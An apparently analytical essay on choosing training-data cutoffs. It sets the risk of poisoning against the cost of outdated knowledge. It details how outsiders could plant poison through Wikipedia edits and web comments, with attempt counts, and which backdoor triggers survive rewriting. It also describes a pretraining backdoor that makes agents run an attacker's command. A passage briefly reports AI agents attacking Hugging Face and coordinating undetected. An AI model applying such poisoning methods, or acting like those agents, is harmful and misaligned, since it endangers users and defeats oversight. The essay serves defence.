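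The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't repeat the edit. If they use other accounts to restore it three times, and editors take 2.5 hours to remove it each time, it will be on the page for 10 of the 24 hours, and the protection drops from 90% to 58%. The average also hides large differences between articles. For an obscure article that nobody checks for a day, a random order gives no protection.

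The engineers' tickets about the new exports cover speed, reliability and file layout, but do not mention a random order. Carlini and colleagues thought a waiting period would be more comprehensive, because trusted editors' reverts could then be applied to the dump before its release.

### Comments on other people's pages

Most training text comes from websites that have no volunteers to patrol them. Graf and colleagues studied one way in, which is to post comments. They developed a method called HalfLife to estimate how likely it is that a comment ends up in the training data, and they split the question into three probabilities:

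P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get the 3.4% figure, they looked for signs of a comment system in 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 snapshot. To test what happens after a comment is posted, they replaced some of the existing comments in stored copies of pages with their own, without posting anything on a real website. Their comments were short questions with answers, averaging 37.5 words. The program that extracts readable text from a page kept 71.9% of these inserted comments.

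Most of the losses came in filtering. Simple rules, such as those on length and repetition, let through 28.8% of the pages, the English-text filter let through 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three. Pages with their original comments did only slightly better, at 7.2%, so the filters were mostly rejecting pages for reasons other than the poison.

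This also limits what an attacker can gain by testing drafts on published filters, since a better comment can't do much for a page that the filter would reject anyway. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, but survival did not improve significantly.

At 0.13%, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250/0.0013), where each attempt is a page picked at random from the crawl. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments at all, so the attacker would need to post far fewer than 190,000 comments. Graf and colleagues conclude that automated posting could reach the necessary volume.

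The 0.13% estimate is rough, and probably too high for an attacker who posts without accounts, because it treats every page with comments as open to the attacker. In a separate count from the same snapshot, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, had a form that accepted comments without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the probability would fall to about 0.03%, and 250 documents would require more than 800,000 attempts. Spam filters that run on the website's server would lower the probability further, but Graf and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see these in the stored pages. They also tested only the Dolma 3 filters, and a commercial developer's crawler and filters may be more or less strict.

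### What the comments do to a model

To test the effect on models, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with small amounts of their text praising one brand over its rival. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to a new statement favouring the promoted brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. An unbiased model would do this about half the time.

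They measured this before and after instruction tuning, the additional training that turns a model which only continues text into one that follows requests. The tuning data contained no poison. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Parameters | Share of poisoned tokens | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
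| 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the smallest share of poison, 0.001%, affected the large model almost four times as much as the small one. But the large model was trained on twenty times as much text, so the same share contained twenty times as much poison. The small model at 0.01% was trained on half as much poison as the large model at 0.001%, and the two shifted by similar amounts. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

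Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the highest share of poison, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift and the 1.3-billion-parameter model less than 15%. The test used only 20 statements for each of the three pairs of names, so the remaining two or three points may be little more than noise. The poison in the table was written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels so that it looked like ordinary text, the largest model showed no bias towards the promoted name after tuning.

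The figure of 250 comes from a backdoor that produced gibberish, so combining it with the 190,000 attempts doesn't show that 250 comments can change a model's opinions. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% was some 520,000 tokens of poison, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used. At their estimated rate, getting that many into the data would take over 7 million attempts, and instruction tuning mostly removed the resulting bias. The models are tiny by 2026 standards, though, and the trend towards weaker effects after tuning may not hold in models a thousand times larger.

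### Why advertisements don't work

Advertising networks also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, and buying an advertisement is easier than getting past a spam filter. Graf and colleagues therefore thought advertisements might be another way into the data. They examined more than a million advertising slots in the same Common Crawl snapshot and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because websites send only a placeholder that a script in the reader's browser fills in later, and Common Crawl doesn't run these scripts.

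Some crawlers do, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots now had an advertisement, but 76% were in frames, which are separate documents inside the page whose text the crawler could not read from the page itself. Another 5.6% had readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. It was either stray program code or a list of topics that Google displays when it has no advertisement for the slot.

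This rules out the automated networks, but not sponsored articles. Graf and colleagues left those out because the website's owner chooses or approves each one, which makes them hard to place on a large scale. Checking them would still have been useful, because a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents doesn't require large-scale placement.

### Which poisons survive rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four types of it in pages that had passed all the filters, using at least 250 pages for each type. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

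The gibberish and its trigger survived in only 1.2% of the pages. Another attack trains a model to repeat its instructions when it reads a trigger, and its text survived in 1.0%. A third attack pairs a trigger with harmful answers. The harmful content survived in 70% of the pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. The claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%, which makes sense because a good paraphrase preserves a paragraph's claims.

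Rewriting therefore works best against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters. If it removed 98.8% of the gibberish documents, an attacker would need about 21,000 of them to remain after filtering for 250 to survive the rewriting. It helps much less against plain false statements, whose effect instruction tuning weakened in the larger models. A developer who used both methods would have some protection against both attacks, but only if the original pages were kept out of the training data. An attacker could presumably also choose a trigger that a paraphrase would preserve, such as an ordinary phrase. Graf and colleagues tried some other triggers, which survived no better, but they didn't test many kinds of backdoor.

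### How long the tampering stays on the page

Time helps against a short-lived edit because editors have already found and undone it. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles with the time of each edit, so a developer using a 2022 dump can check whether editors undid a change soon after the dump copied it. If they did, the dump still contains the bad sentence, but the developer has a good reason to remove it.

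This works only for tampering that somebody notices. According to a Wikimedia Phabricator description of Wikipedia's patrols, automated systems often revert an edit within seconds, and editors who watch recent changes catch others within minutes. Edits that get past both remain until a reader happens to notice them. The Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026), in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, counted 467 million reverted edits across all of Wikimedia's wikis. Editors or bots undid 55% of them within 48 hours, but took more than a year to undo 13%. These figures don't measure vandalism, because they include harmless edits, and on many small Wiktionaries, the foundation's dictionaries, almost every revert came in a later month. Still, they show that a revert can come long after a snapshot.

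Errors that look credible can last for years, even on Wikipedia. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports on 1,181 citations of retracted scientific papers. Editors took a median of 3.68 years to correct citations that had been added before the retraction. Nobody had planted these citations, and readers had to know about the retraction to see the problem. A carefully written false claim would be similarly hard to spot.

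A comment on the cycling club's hub-gear guide could easily last longer, and a developer would have no list of reverts to consult. Even a developer who waits until 2030 to use the 2024 copy may not know that a comment from March 2023 is malicious. Using a copy from before March 2023 would avoid the comment, even if nobody ever found out that it was malicious.

Developers can also deal with comments directly. Graf and colleagues suggest removing them during text extraction, giving less weight to pages with open forms, or comparing snapshots of the same page and flagging comments that appeared in between. Removing all comments would be simplest, but would throw away useful text, such as a reader's correction to the club's instructions. Comparing snapshots loses less, but most new comments aren't tampering, so the developer would still have to decide which ones to trust.

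## What a model loses when recent data is left out

How much a model loses from a trusted cutoff depends on what people will use it for. An older copy of a guide to hub gears is nearly as useful as a new one, because hub gears have hardly changed, but an older page about tax allowances or a software library may be wrong.

Studies from around 2022 showed that language models do worse on text from after their training data ends. Most used a single kind of text, such as news or tweets, and ten or fewer points in time. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *TiC-LM*, using 114 Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024.

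### Training a model one month at a time

The researchers filtered each month's pages separately and removed near-copies only within a month, so that no month's data depended on later ones. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from May 2013 and then on the other 113 months in order, up to a total of 440 billion tokens. They also ran shorter tests, some with models of 1 billion parameters. They tested a saved copy of the model from roughly each year. The copy from January 2019, for example, shows what a model with that cutoff would be like.

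They scored these copies on pages from every month that they had kept out of training. The score was perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each token from the tokens before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)),

where *N* is the number of tokens. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Some months are harder to predict than others, so Li and colleagues subtracted the score of a reference model, trained from scratch on all the months up to July 2024:

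*R(i, j)* = log perplexity of the model with data up to month *i*, on text from month *j* − log perplexity of the reference model on the same text.

An *R* of 0.1 means that the perplexity is about 10% higher than the reference model's.

### Which subjects age fastest

The table gives average values of *R* for the 3-billion-parameter model, trained on each new month of data without repeating older months. The first column of figures is for test text from about when the training data ended, and the second is for later text. For web pages in general, the later text was on average about four years newer than the training data.

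| Test text | Same period | Later text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| Web pages in general | −0.011 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| News sites | −0.001 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Stack Overflow (programming answers) | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.097 |
| Wikipedia passages that had just changed | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.046 |
| Answers about English usage | 0.044 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
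| Wikipedia passages that had not just changed | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | 0.013 | −0.017 |

The loss did not grow at all for mathematics or for NumPy, a Python numerical library that dates back to 1995. It grew about twice as fast for news and programming answers as for changed Wikipedia passages. It grew fastest for PyTorch, but that figure exaggerates the loss from a moderately old cutoff, because the documentation came from releases between 2021 and 2024 and some of the models had data only up to 2014, two years before PyTorch existed.

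The figure for general web pages is probably also too high. The early copies of the model had trained on little more than 110 billion tokens and the last one on 440 billion, so some of the difference comes from less training. Perplexity also counts every token, including menus, layout and phrasing, which change over the years even when the facts stay the same. For Wikipedia passages, Li and colleagues scored only the proper nouns, which is closer to a test of facts, and found much smaller differences. Even passages classed as unchanged got harder to predict, but they were unchanged only since the previous Wikipedia dump, and people may have written many of them after the model's data ended.

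These figures can't be converted into a number of wrong answers. The researchers wrote factual questions, but their models answered so few correctly that the trends were mostly noise.

Training on old data seems to reduce general ability very little. On 22 standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge that do not depend on the date, the model trained only on data from May 2013 averaged 48.5%. A model retrained on all the data up to July 2024 averaged 50.6%. Eleven years of newer web pages added about two points, and the newer model had also trained on twice as much text. The models were small and the tests fairly easy, but the results suggest that a model with an old cutoff mostly loses specific knowledge.

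### Where old data helps and where it hurts

A model that trains only on the newest month gradually gets worse at older text. To prevent this, Li and colleagues tried replay, which mixes old data into each update. If the new month *t* gets a share α of the update's tokens, each of the *t* − 1 earlier months gets (1 − α)/(*t* − 1).

In one version of replay, every month of data got an equal share of each update, so by the end less than 1% of each update was new. This lowered the loss on later text from 0.013 to −0.022 for mathematics and from 0.065 to 0.041 for NumPy. But it raised the loss for the faster-moving subjects, from 0.142 to 0.176 for Stack Overflow and from 0.175 to 0.238 for PyTorch. Much of the replayed data was older than PyTorch, so the model could learn nothing about PyTorch from it.

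The most useful snapshots for mathematics were from before February 2016. This may be due as much to changes in the mix of websites in Common Crawl as to mathematics itself. For instance, the shares of news and Wikipedia pages fell sharply in 2017. A developer who picks a cutoff therefore also picks a mix of websites, and should check that it covers the subjects they care about well.

The best compromise devoted half of each update to the new month's data and lowered the learning rate over time. Li and colleagues compared it with retraining a model from scratch about every two years, which took 2.6 times as much computation (1.16 trillion tokens in total against 440 billion). On general web pages, the updated model had almost the same loss as the retrained ones on older text (−0.002 against −0.003) and a slightly lower loss on later text (0.154 against 0.163). Retraining did better on NumPy,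 with a loss on later text of 0.015 against 0.043, and on the 22 general tests, with a score of 50.6% against 49.3%.

A trusted cutoff is easier to accept because the old data remains worth training on, and a developer can use continued pretraining to update an existing model with newer text instead of training a new one from scratch.

### Outdated code

Outdated knowledge is easiest to measure in software, because a program either runs or fails. Suppose a model learned to call scipy.histogram, a function (a named operation) in the SciPy library. The maintainers later removed it and told users to call numpy.histogram instead. Without newer data, the model will keep suggesting scipy.histogram, and programs that call it will crash.

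*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 29 releases of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It separated functions that stayed the same in all the releases from functions that were added, removed or changed. GPT-5.4, which did best overall, scored 92.0 on the stable functions and 86.4 on the others. The earlier GPT-5.1 scored 83.8 and 71.6. The gap fell from 12.2 points to 5.6 within a few model versions and may well be narrower now.

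The researchers also sorted the releases by whether they came before or after each model's reported cutoff. For models whose cutoff fell between the first and last releases, scores on changed functions dropped by 4.8 points over the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Scores on stable functions stayed flat. The 8.3-point drop probably reflects closer to one year of missing data than three. All the releases predate August 2025, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) gives GPT-5's reported cutoff as September 2024, so no release came more than eleven months after that model's cutoff.

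Even so, the cutoff may not cause the whole drop. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse on the newest releases in the test, although their cutoffs are later than all of the releases. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to how little code used those releases by the time of training. Programmers take months or years to adopt a new release, so a snapshot made soon after a release contains few examples of its use.

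The library versions that models recommend show the same delay. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each library. Every model's median version was older than its cutoff, by 9 to 31 months. The lowest and highest figures are unreliable because the researchers got those models' cutoffs by asking the models themselves. GPT-5.4 has a published cutoff of August 2025, and its median version was about 16 months older, from around April 2024. If the delay stayed the same, a model with a cutoff of August 2022 would typically recommend versions from around April 2021.

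Old versions often have known security flaws. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks ended up with at least one vulnerable version. A newer cutoff would not have fixed most of these flaws, because 72% to 91% of them were already public before the model's cutoff and the models recommended whatever version was most common in their data. Three quarters of the version numbers given for requests, a popular library for fetching web pages, were the same.

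Li and colleagues saw a similar delay on Wikipedia, where models often performed best on text from a given month only after training on web pages from years later. Training data therefore covers the last year before any cutoff thinly. Moving the cutoff back a year removes that year's events and many of the pages that would have explained the year before. But a developer who insists on data up to last month gets less from the newest snapshots than their dates suggest.

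### When the model doesn't notice

A model with out-of-date knowledge may not look for newer information even when it can. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and 16,444 PyTorch tasks that each named the required version, and it never used the tool. An old function name looks familiar to the model, so nothing prompts a search. Reasoning didn't remove the problem either. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1's gap between stable and changed functions grew from 7.5 points on the oldest PyTorch release to 24.8 on the newest. With reasoning, it grew from 5.2 to 21.7.

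Correct documentation helps but does not always override what a model learned in training. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 library changes made after December 2023 and told 11 models about each one. Of the programs that tried to follow the change, 42.55% ran successfully when the model was given only a short description of it, and 66.36% did when the model was given the full documentation. The newest general-purpose model in the test was GPT-4o-mini, so current models would presumably do better.

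Models are also unreliable about today's date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested in two ways which year a model takes to be the present. After fine-tuning, both tests gave answers within a year of the end of the training data. A model with a 2022 cutoff would therefore probably answer in 2026 as if it were still 2022 or 2023. A developer can correct the year the model states, but the paper reports that existing methods leave deeper associations with the old year in place. An older cutoff makes this error larger, and more of the model's advice is likely to be out of date without any warning to the user.

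### News, science and law

For news, the best evidence comes from adding recent data to finished models. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) took six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on educational web pages from after the cutoff, up to June 2025. Five of the models had a cutoff of December 2023 and one had a cutoff of August 2024. The researchers also asked the models questions drawn from daily news. The score, Macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers the same weight as common ones.

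The score rose by an average of 0.043 on events after the cutoff. It also rose by 0.027 on events before the cutoff, probably because many of the new pages were fresh copies of old ones. So only about 0.016 of the gain is clearly due to newer knowledge, and retraining two of the models changed their scores by almost that much. But the gain grew steadily for more recent events, as one would expect if the knowledge was real. Results across models ranged from a gain of 0.09 for one with 7 billion parameters to a slight loss for one with 1 billion.

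The measured benefit of training on about a year of news is small, but it probably underestimates what a large model would lose without that data. Small models absorb new facts poorly, and a model with a good average score can still fail to answer a question about a recent event, such as who won last month's election.

The effect of leaving out recent data is much less certain for science and law. Some of the studies from around 2022 included scientific text, but Li and colleagues tested neither scientific papers nor legal texts. An average score could be especially misleading for law, because most of a tax code stays the same from one year to the next. A model with three-year-old data would predict nearly all of it well, yet one outdated threshold is enough to make its advice wrong. Old scientific data can also lead to wrong advice if a later trial has overturned a treatment. Developers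 in either field should test their models on known changes, such as amended statutes, rather than on a random sample of text.

### More of the new web is written by machines

Apart from the risk of poisoning, recent web data has the drawback that language models wrote a growing part of it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They used programs that detect machine-written text and corrected for the programs' known errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022.

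The share of machine-written text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Counting back from August 2026 at these rates gives a share of about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025. The increase varied widely between sites, and the share had reached 11.6% on the few hundred most central websites, such as Wikimedia's and the Internet Archive's, compared with 27.5% on the least connected sites. The small sites where nobody removes planted comments therefore also have the most machine-written text.

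A cutoff at the end of 2022 would exclude nearly all of this machine-written text without anyone having to detect it, which is difficult, particularly outside English. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tried found only about 15% of the machine-written samples in other languages. Excluding the text is useful only if the text is harmful.

### The argument over model collapse

The main fear is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. Rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first, since a model produces them less often than people do. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) takes the pessimistic view that even a small proportion of machine-made data can start a collapse that is nearly impossible to reverse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a mathematical result in which as little as 0.1% of such data can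 stop a model from improving as its training data grows.

Others reply that these results depend on whether the human-written data is kept. In many of the experiments that ended in collapse, each generation's output replaced the original data. Web developers normally add new text to what they already have, and *Context Collapse* cites a proof and experiments in which this limits the damage. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that others have argued that keeping the old data only delays collapse.

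The largest experiment on one round of training gave mixed results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on web pages, model-generated text and mixtures of the two. At large data sizes, training with one third model-rewritten web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on ordinary web pages alone. Textbooks invented by a model were much less useful. Training on them alone, or on a mixture with two thirds textbooks, gave clearly worse results than training on web pages, although a mixture with one third textbooks eventually gave better results.

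The researchers made their text specifically for training, so these results may not apply to a raw crawl. A rewritten page still contains what its human author knew, but a crawl also collects websites that publish thousands of machine-written articles to attract advertising, and these may contain nothing new or true. Öncel and colleagues provide a more realistic but indirect test. Their web pages came from 2024 and 2025, when, by the estimates above, about 7% to 14% of pages contained machine-written text, and the models' average score on 13 general tests changed by less than 0.01. However, they had selected the pages for educational quality, which may have removed the worst machine-written text.

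Every crawl since 2023 has contained far more than 0.1% machine-written text, yet models have steadily improved since then, so that amount is probably not enough to stop progress in practice. The models might still have improved more on cleaner data. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the machine-written pages of a recent crawl and one without them. For now, machine-written text is a fairly weak reason to prefer an older cutoff, and protection from poisoning is a much stronger one. Machine-written text does reduce the value of the newest snapshots, however, and could become more important if its share continues to rise by 8 points a year.

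### The cost of one year and of three

The table shows one-year-old and three-year-old data separately where the measurements allow. The averages from Li and colleagues combine gaps of up to ten years, so the table can use them only where the loss did not grow or was small even after eleven years. "Not found" means that evidence is missing, not that the loss is zero.

| Use | Cost of data one year old | Cost of data three years old |
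|---|---|---|
| News questions | 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, in models of up to 8 billion parameters (Öncel and colleagues) | Not found |
| Library functions that changed | Up to about 8 points out of 100 (Cipollone and colleagues) | Not found |
| Library functions that stayed the same | Practically none (Cipollone and colleagues) | Not found |
| Science | Not found | Not found |
| Law | Not found | Not found |
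| Mathematics | No growth in loss on average (Li and colleagues) | No growth in loss on average (Li and colleagues) |
| General tests that do not depend on the date | Probably under 2 points out of 100, in small models (Li and colleagues) | Probably under 2 points out of 100, in small models (Li and colleagues) |

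## Choosing the cutoff date and the waiting period

How much recent data a developer should give up depends on when attackers first had reason to poison training data and how long people take to find tampering.

A developer can use a fixed cutoff date or a waiting period. A fixed date, such as the end of 2022, stays the same unless evidence of earlier attacks turns up, so the training data becomes more outdated each year. A waiting period is the time between capturing data and admitting it to training. With a six-month waiting period, the developer's newest data is always six months old, and the developer relies on somebody finding any tampering within those six months.

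### Since when have people had reason to poison models?

Nobody knows when anyone first seriously tried to poison a language model's training data, so the evidence for any particular cutoff date is indirect. The motive became much stronger in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and language models gained a mass audience. The methods are a little older. Eric Wallace and colleagues described concealed triggers for text models in 2021, but such work generally assumed that the attacker could get text into the training data. In February 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed how an outsider could do so by buying cheap expired domains and making well-timed Wikipedia edits. Their paper led several dataset makers to add hashes, but it also gave its readers a practical method of attack.

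By January 2026, some people were openly trying to poison models. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that had started the week before. Poison Fountain gives website owners links they can hide in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers collect computer code corrupted with logic errors and other bugs. According to its website, the project aims to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told the news site The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies, but Landymore reports this only second-hand. It is unclear how many websites have joined.

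AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit forum about data poisoning, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August, and that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Neither report shows that training data was tampered with. Most of the forum's followers probably never post any poison, and search summaries usually draw on pages that the system has just looked up, so the rabies claim could have appeared without any change to training data.

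The people running these campaigns want publicity. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes data poisoning as partly an act of protest. Someone who wanted a hidden backdoor would keep quiet about it, so the campaigns are good evidence that people have tried to poison the web since January 2026, but not that the web was free of such attempts before then.

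| Cutoff | What it avoids | Age of the newest data in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | Everything since the 2021 work on concealed triggers in text models | 6 years |
| End of 2022 | Everything since the 2023 paper on practical attacks, and nearly all the time since ChatGPT's release | 4 years |
| September 2025 | Everything since the finding that 250 documents can be enough | 14 months |
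| End of 2025 | Poison Fountain and the Reddit forum | 11 months |

The end of 2022 seems the best cutoff for a developer who wants a strict rule. Nobody had yet published a cheap way to tamper with training data, and ChatGPT was only a month old, so this cutoff also excludes nearly all machine-written text. Going back to 2020 would give up two more years of data to avoid a threat for which there is hardly any evidence. The end of 2025 is a much weaker choice than it may seem, because attackers could have used the published methods for almost three years without being noticed.

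### The proposal to stop at April 2026

Some people want a cutoff for reasons unrelated to tampering. *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026*, a post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, responds to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face. The post argues that future models should not train on anything that resulted from the attack, because they could learn how the agents coordinated and how people reacted, and use this to avoid detection. It proposes April because the earliest published case of models coordinating undetected is from May, and says the date should move earlier if a developer reveals an earlier case.

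A commenter on the same page objects that excluding the reports would not help much, because the misconduct came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and not from reading about badly behaved AI. A reply to this comment is that developers are very unlikely to give up reinforcement learning, and should at least not supply it with specific examples of how to misbehave.

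Neither side has measurements, although according to the post, developers could get some by training models with and without the news coverage. The objection is probably right about the cause of this incident, since the agents cannot have learned from reports of their own attack, but those reports could still harm the next generation of models.

April 2026 is a poor cutoff for protecting against poisoning because Poison Fountain had already been running for three months. The proposal also rejects a lot of harmless text. Reports of the incident may be accurate and unaltered, so a developer who only wants to exclude them could filter by subject and keep the other text, but the filter would miss some indirect references.

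### How much new data is too much?

Even a small share of data from last month can be dangerous, because clean data mostly doesn't weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents, which were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested. They trained 72 models, including some smaller ones on half or twice the usual amount of clean text, which made little difference.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their proportion in the data. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report cited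 the finding as evidence against the intuition that larger datasets dilute the risk.

So a developer has to limit the number of unvetted documents, not just their share. Suppose one page in a million of Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained the same backdoor. Its 2.14 billion pages would include 2,140 poisoned ones, far more than 250. Adding ten clean snapshots of the same size from before 2023 would cut the poisoned share by about 90% but probably wouldn't weaken the attack. Using only a random 4% of the August pages would work better, because it would leave only about 86 poisoned pages. But an attacker who could poison three pages in a million would still get about 257 into that sample.

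Souly and colleagues did not give their models the safety training that commercial models receive. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the web text a model is trained on first, and used clean data for every later stage, including safety training. The table shows the share of test requests for which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, with 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned.

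| Parameters | Trigger made of ordinary text | Trigger made of a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived the later training, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. But 0.1% of the text amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on only 1.4% of requests. The rate was even lower, 0.8%, with about 50,000 documents, so these low figures are imprecise. Each also comes from a single training run.

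The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, roughly as much text as the 250 longer documents that Souly and colleagues used. The same amount of poison that reliably made models output gibberish made them output a dangerous command only occasionally. This is mildly reassuring, but the attack succeeded more often on larger models in every comparison, and commercial models have far more than 4 billion parameters.

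Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael, and none of the lists contained any German. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on these lists, it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists for users with other names or no name to the training data, the model responded in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

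Clarke and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the poisoned lists can't learn whether German goes with the name or with the task. The clean lists supply the contrast. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and adding unrelated clean data weakened the effect. These were narrow fine-tuning tasks, so nobody knows yet whether pretraining works the same way. The result is a good reason not to test last month's data by training a small model on it alone, since a backdoor might appear only after the developer mixes that data with the rest.

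Dilution does work against cruder sabotage, which is closer to what Poison Fountain is attempting. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how far poison worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text. If ε is the poisoned share of the training text, they found that

Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity over a clean model, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and the length of training. If *a* were 1, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would also cut the damage to a tenth. If *a* were 0.5, it would cut the damage to about a third. A developer who keeps the share of new data small can therefore limit the general harm from a campaign of this kind, even though the same precaution may fail against a backdoor.

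### Measuring an attack by when it began

Since an attacker can always post more documents, *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes measuring attacks by time instead of by number of documents. In this model, every example has a birth date, which is when it became available for collection. The attacker can add or remove as many examples as they like, but cannot set the dates directly. If an attack starts in May, it can't add or remove anything dated April. An archive's capture dates fit this assumption well, unlike the dates that websites print on their own pages.

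They define two measures:

earliness = *t*(end) − *t*(first) + 1

duration = *t*(last) − *t*(first) + 1

Here *t*(end) is when data collection ends, and *t*(first) and *t*(last) are the earliest and latest dates of the examples the attacker added or removed. If a developer collects data until December 2026, an attack that ran from May to July 2026 has an earliness of 8 months and a duration of 3 months.

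A developer who sets a trusted cutoff is assuming that no attack's earliness exceeds the waiting period. If the developer collects data until December 2026 but trains only on data up to December 2025, no attack with an earliness of 12 months or less can affect the model. An attack that began in December 2025 has an earliness of 13 months and can affect it. The number of poisoned documents does not change either result.

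However, the developer loses a year of data even if nobody attacked. Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, keeps the newer data but limits its influence. The developer trains a separate model on each month's data and decides every answer by a vote among the most recent models.

### A vote among 24 monthly models

Suppose that 24 monthly models sort news headlines into categories, and that any attack began at most 8 months ago. The attacker may control all 8 of the newest models, but the 16 older ones cannot have been trained on poisoned data. If those 16 vote 12 to 4 for politics over travel, then in the worst case all 8 newer models vote for travel and the result is a 12 to 12 tie, which politics still wins if the rule for ties favours it. If the older models vote only 11 to 5, the attacker can change the answer to travel, by 13 votes to 11.

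In general, the winning category *y* is safe if, for every other category *y′*,

*V(y)* ≥ *V(y′)* + min(τ, *k*) + *b*,

where *V* counts the votes of the models from before the attack, τ is the greatest earliness that the developer wants to withstand, *k* is the number of models, and *b* is 1 if a tie would go to *y′* and 0 otherwise. The developer only has to count votes to check this, and does not need to know whether an attack took place.

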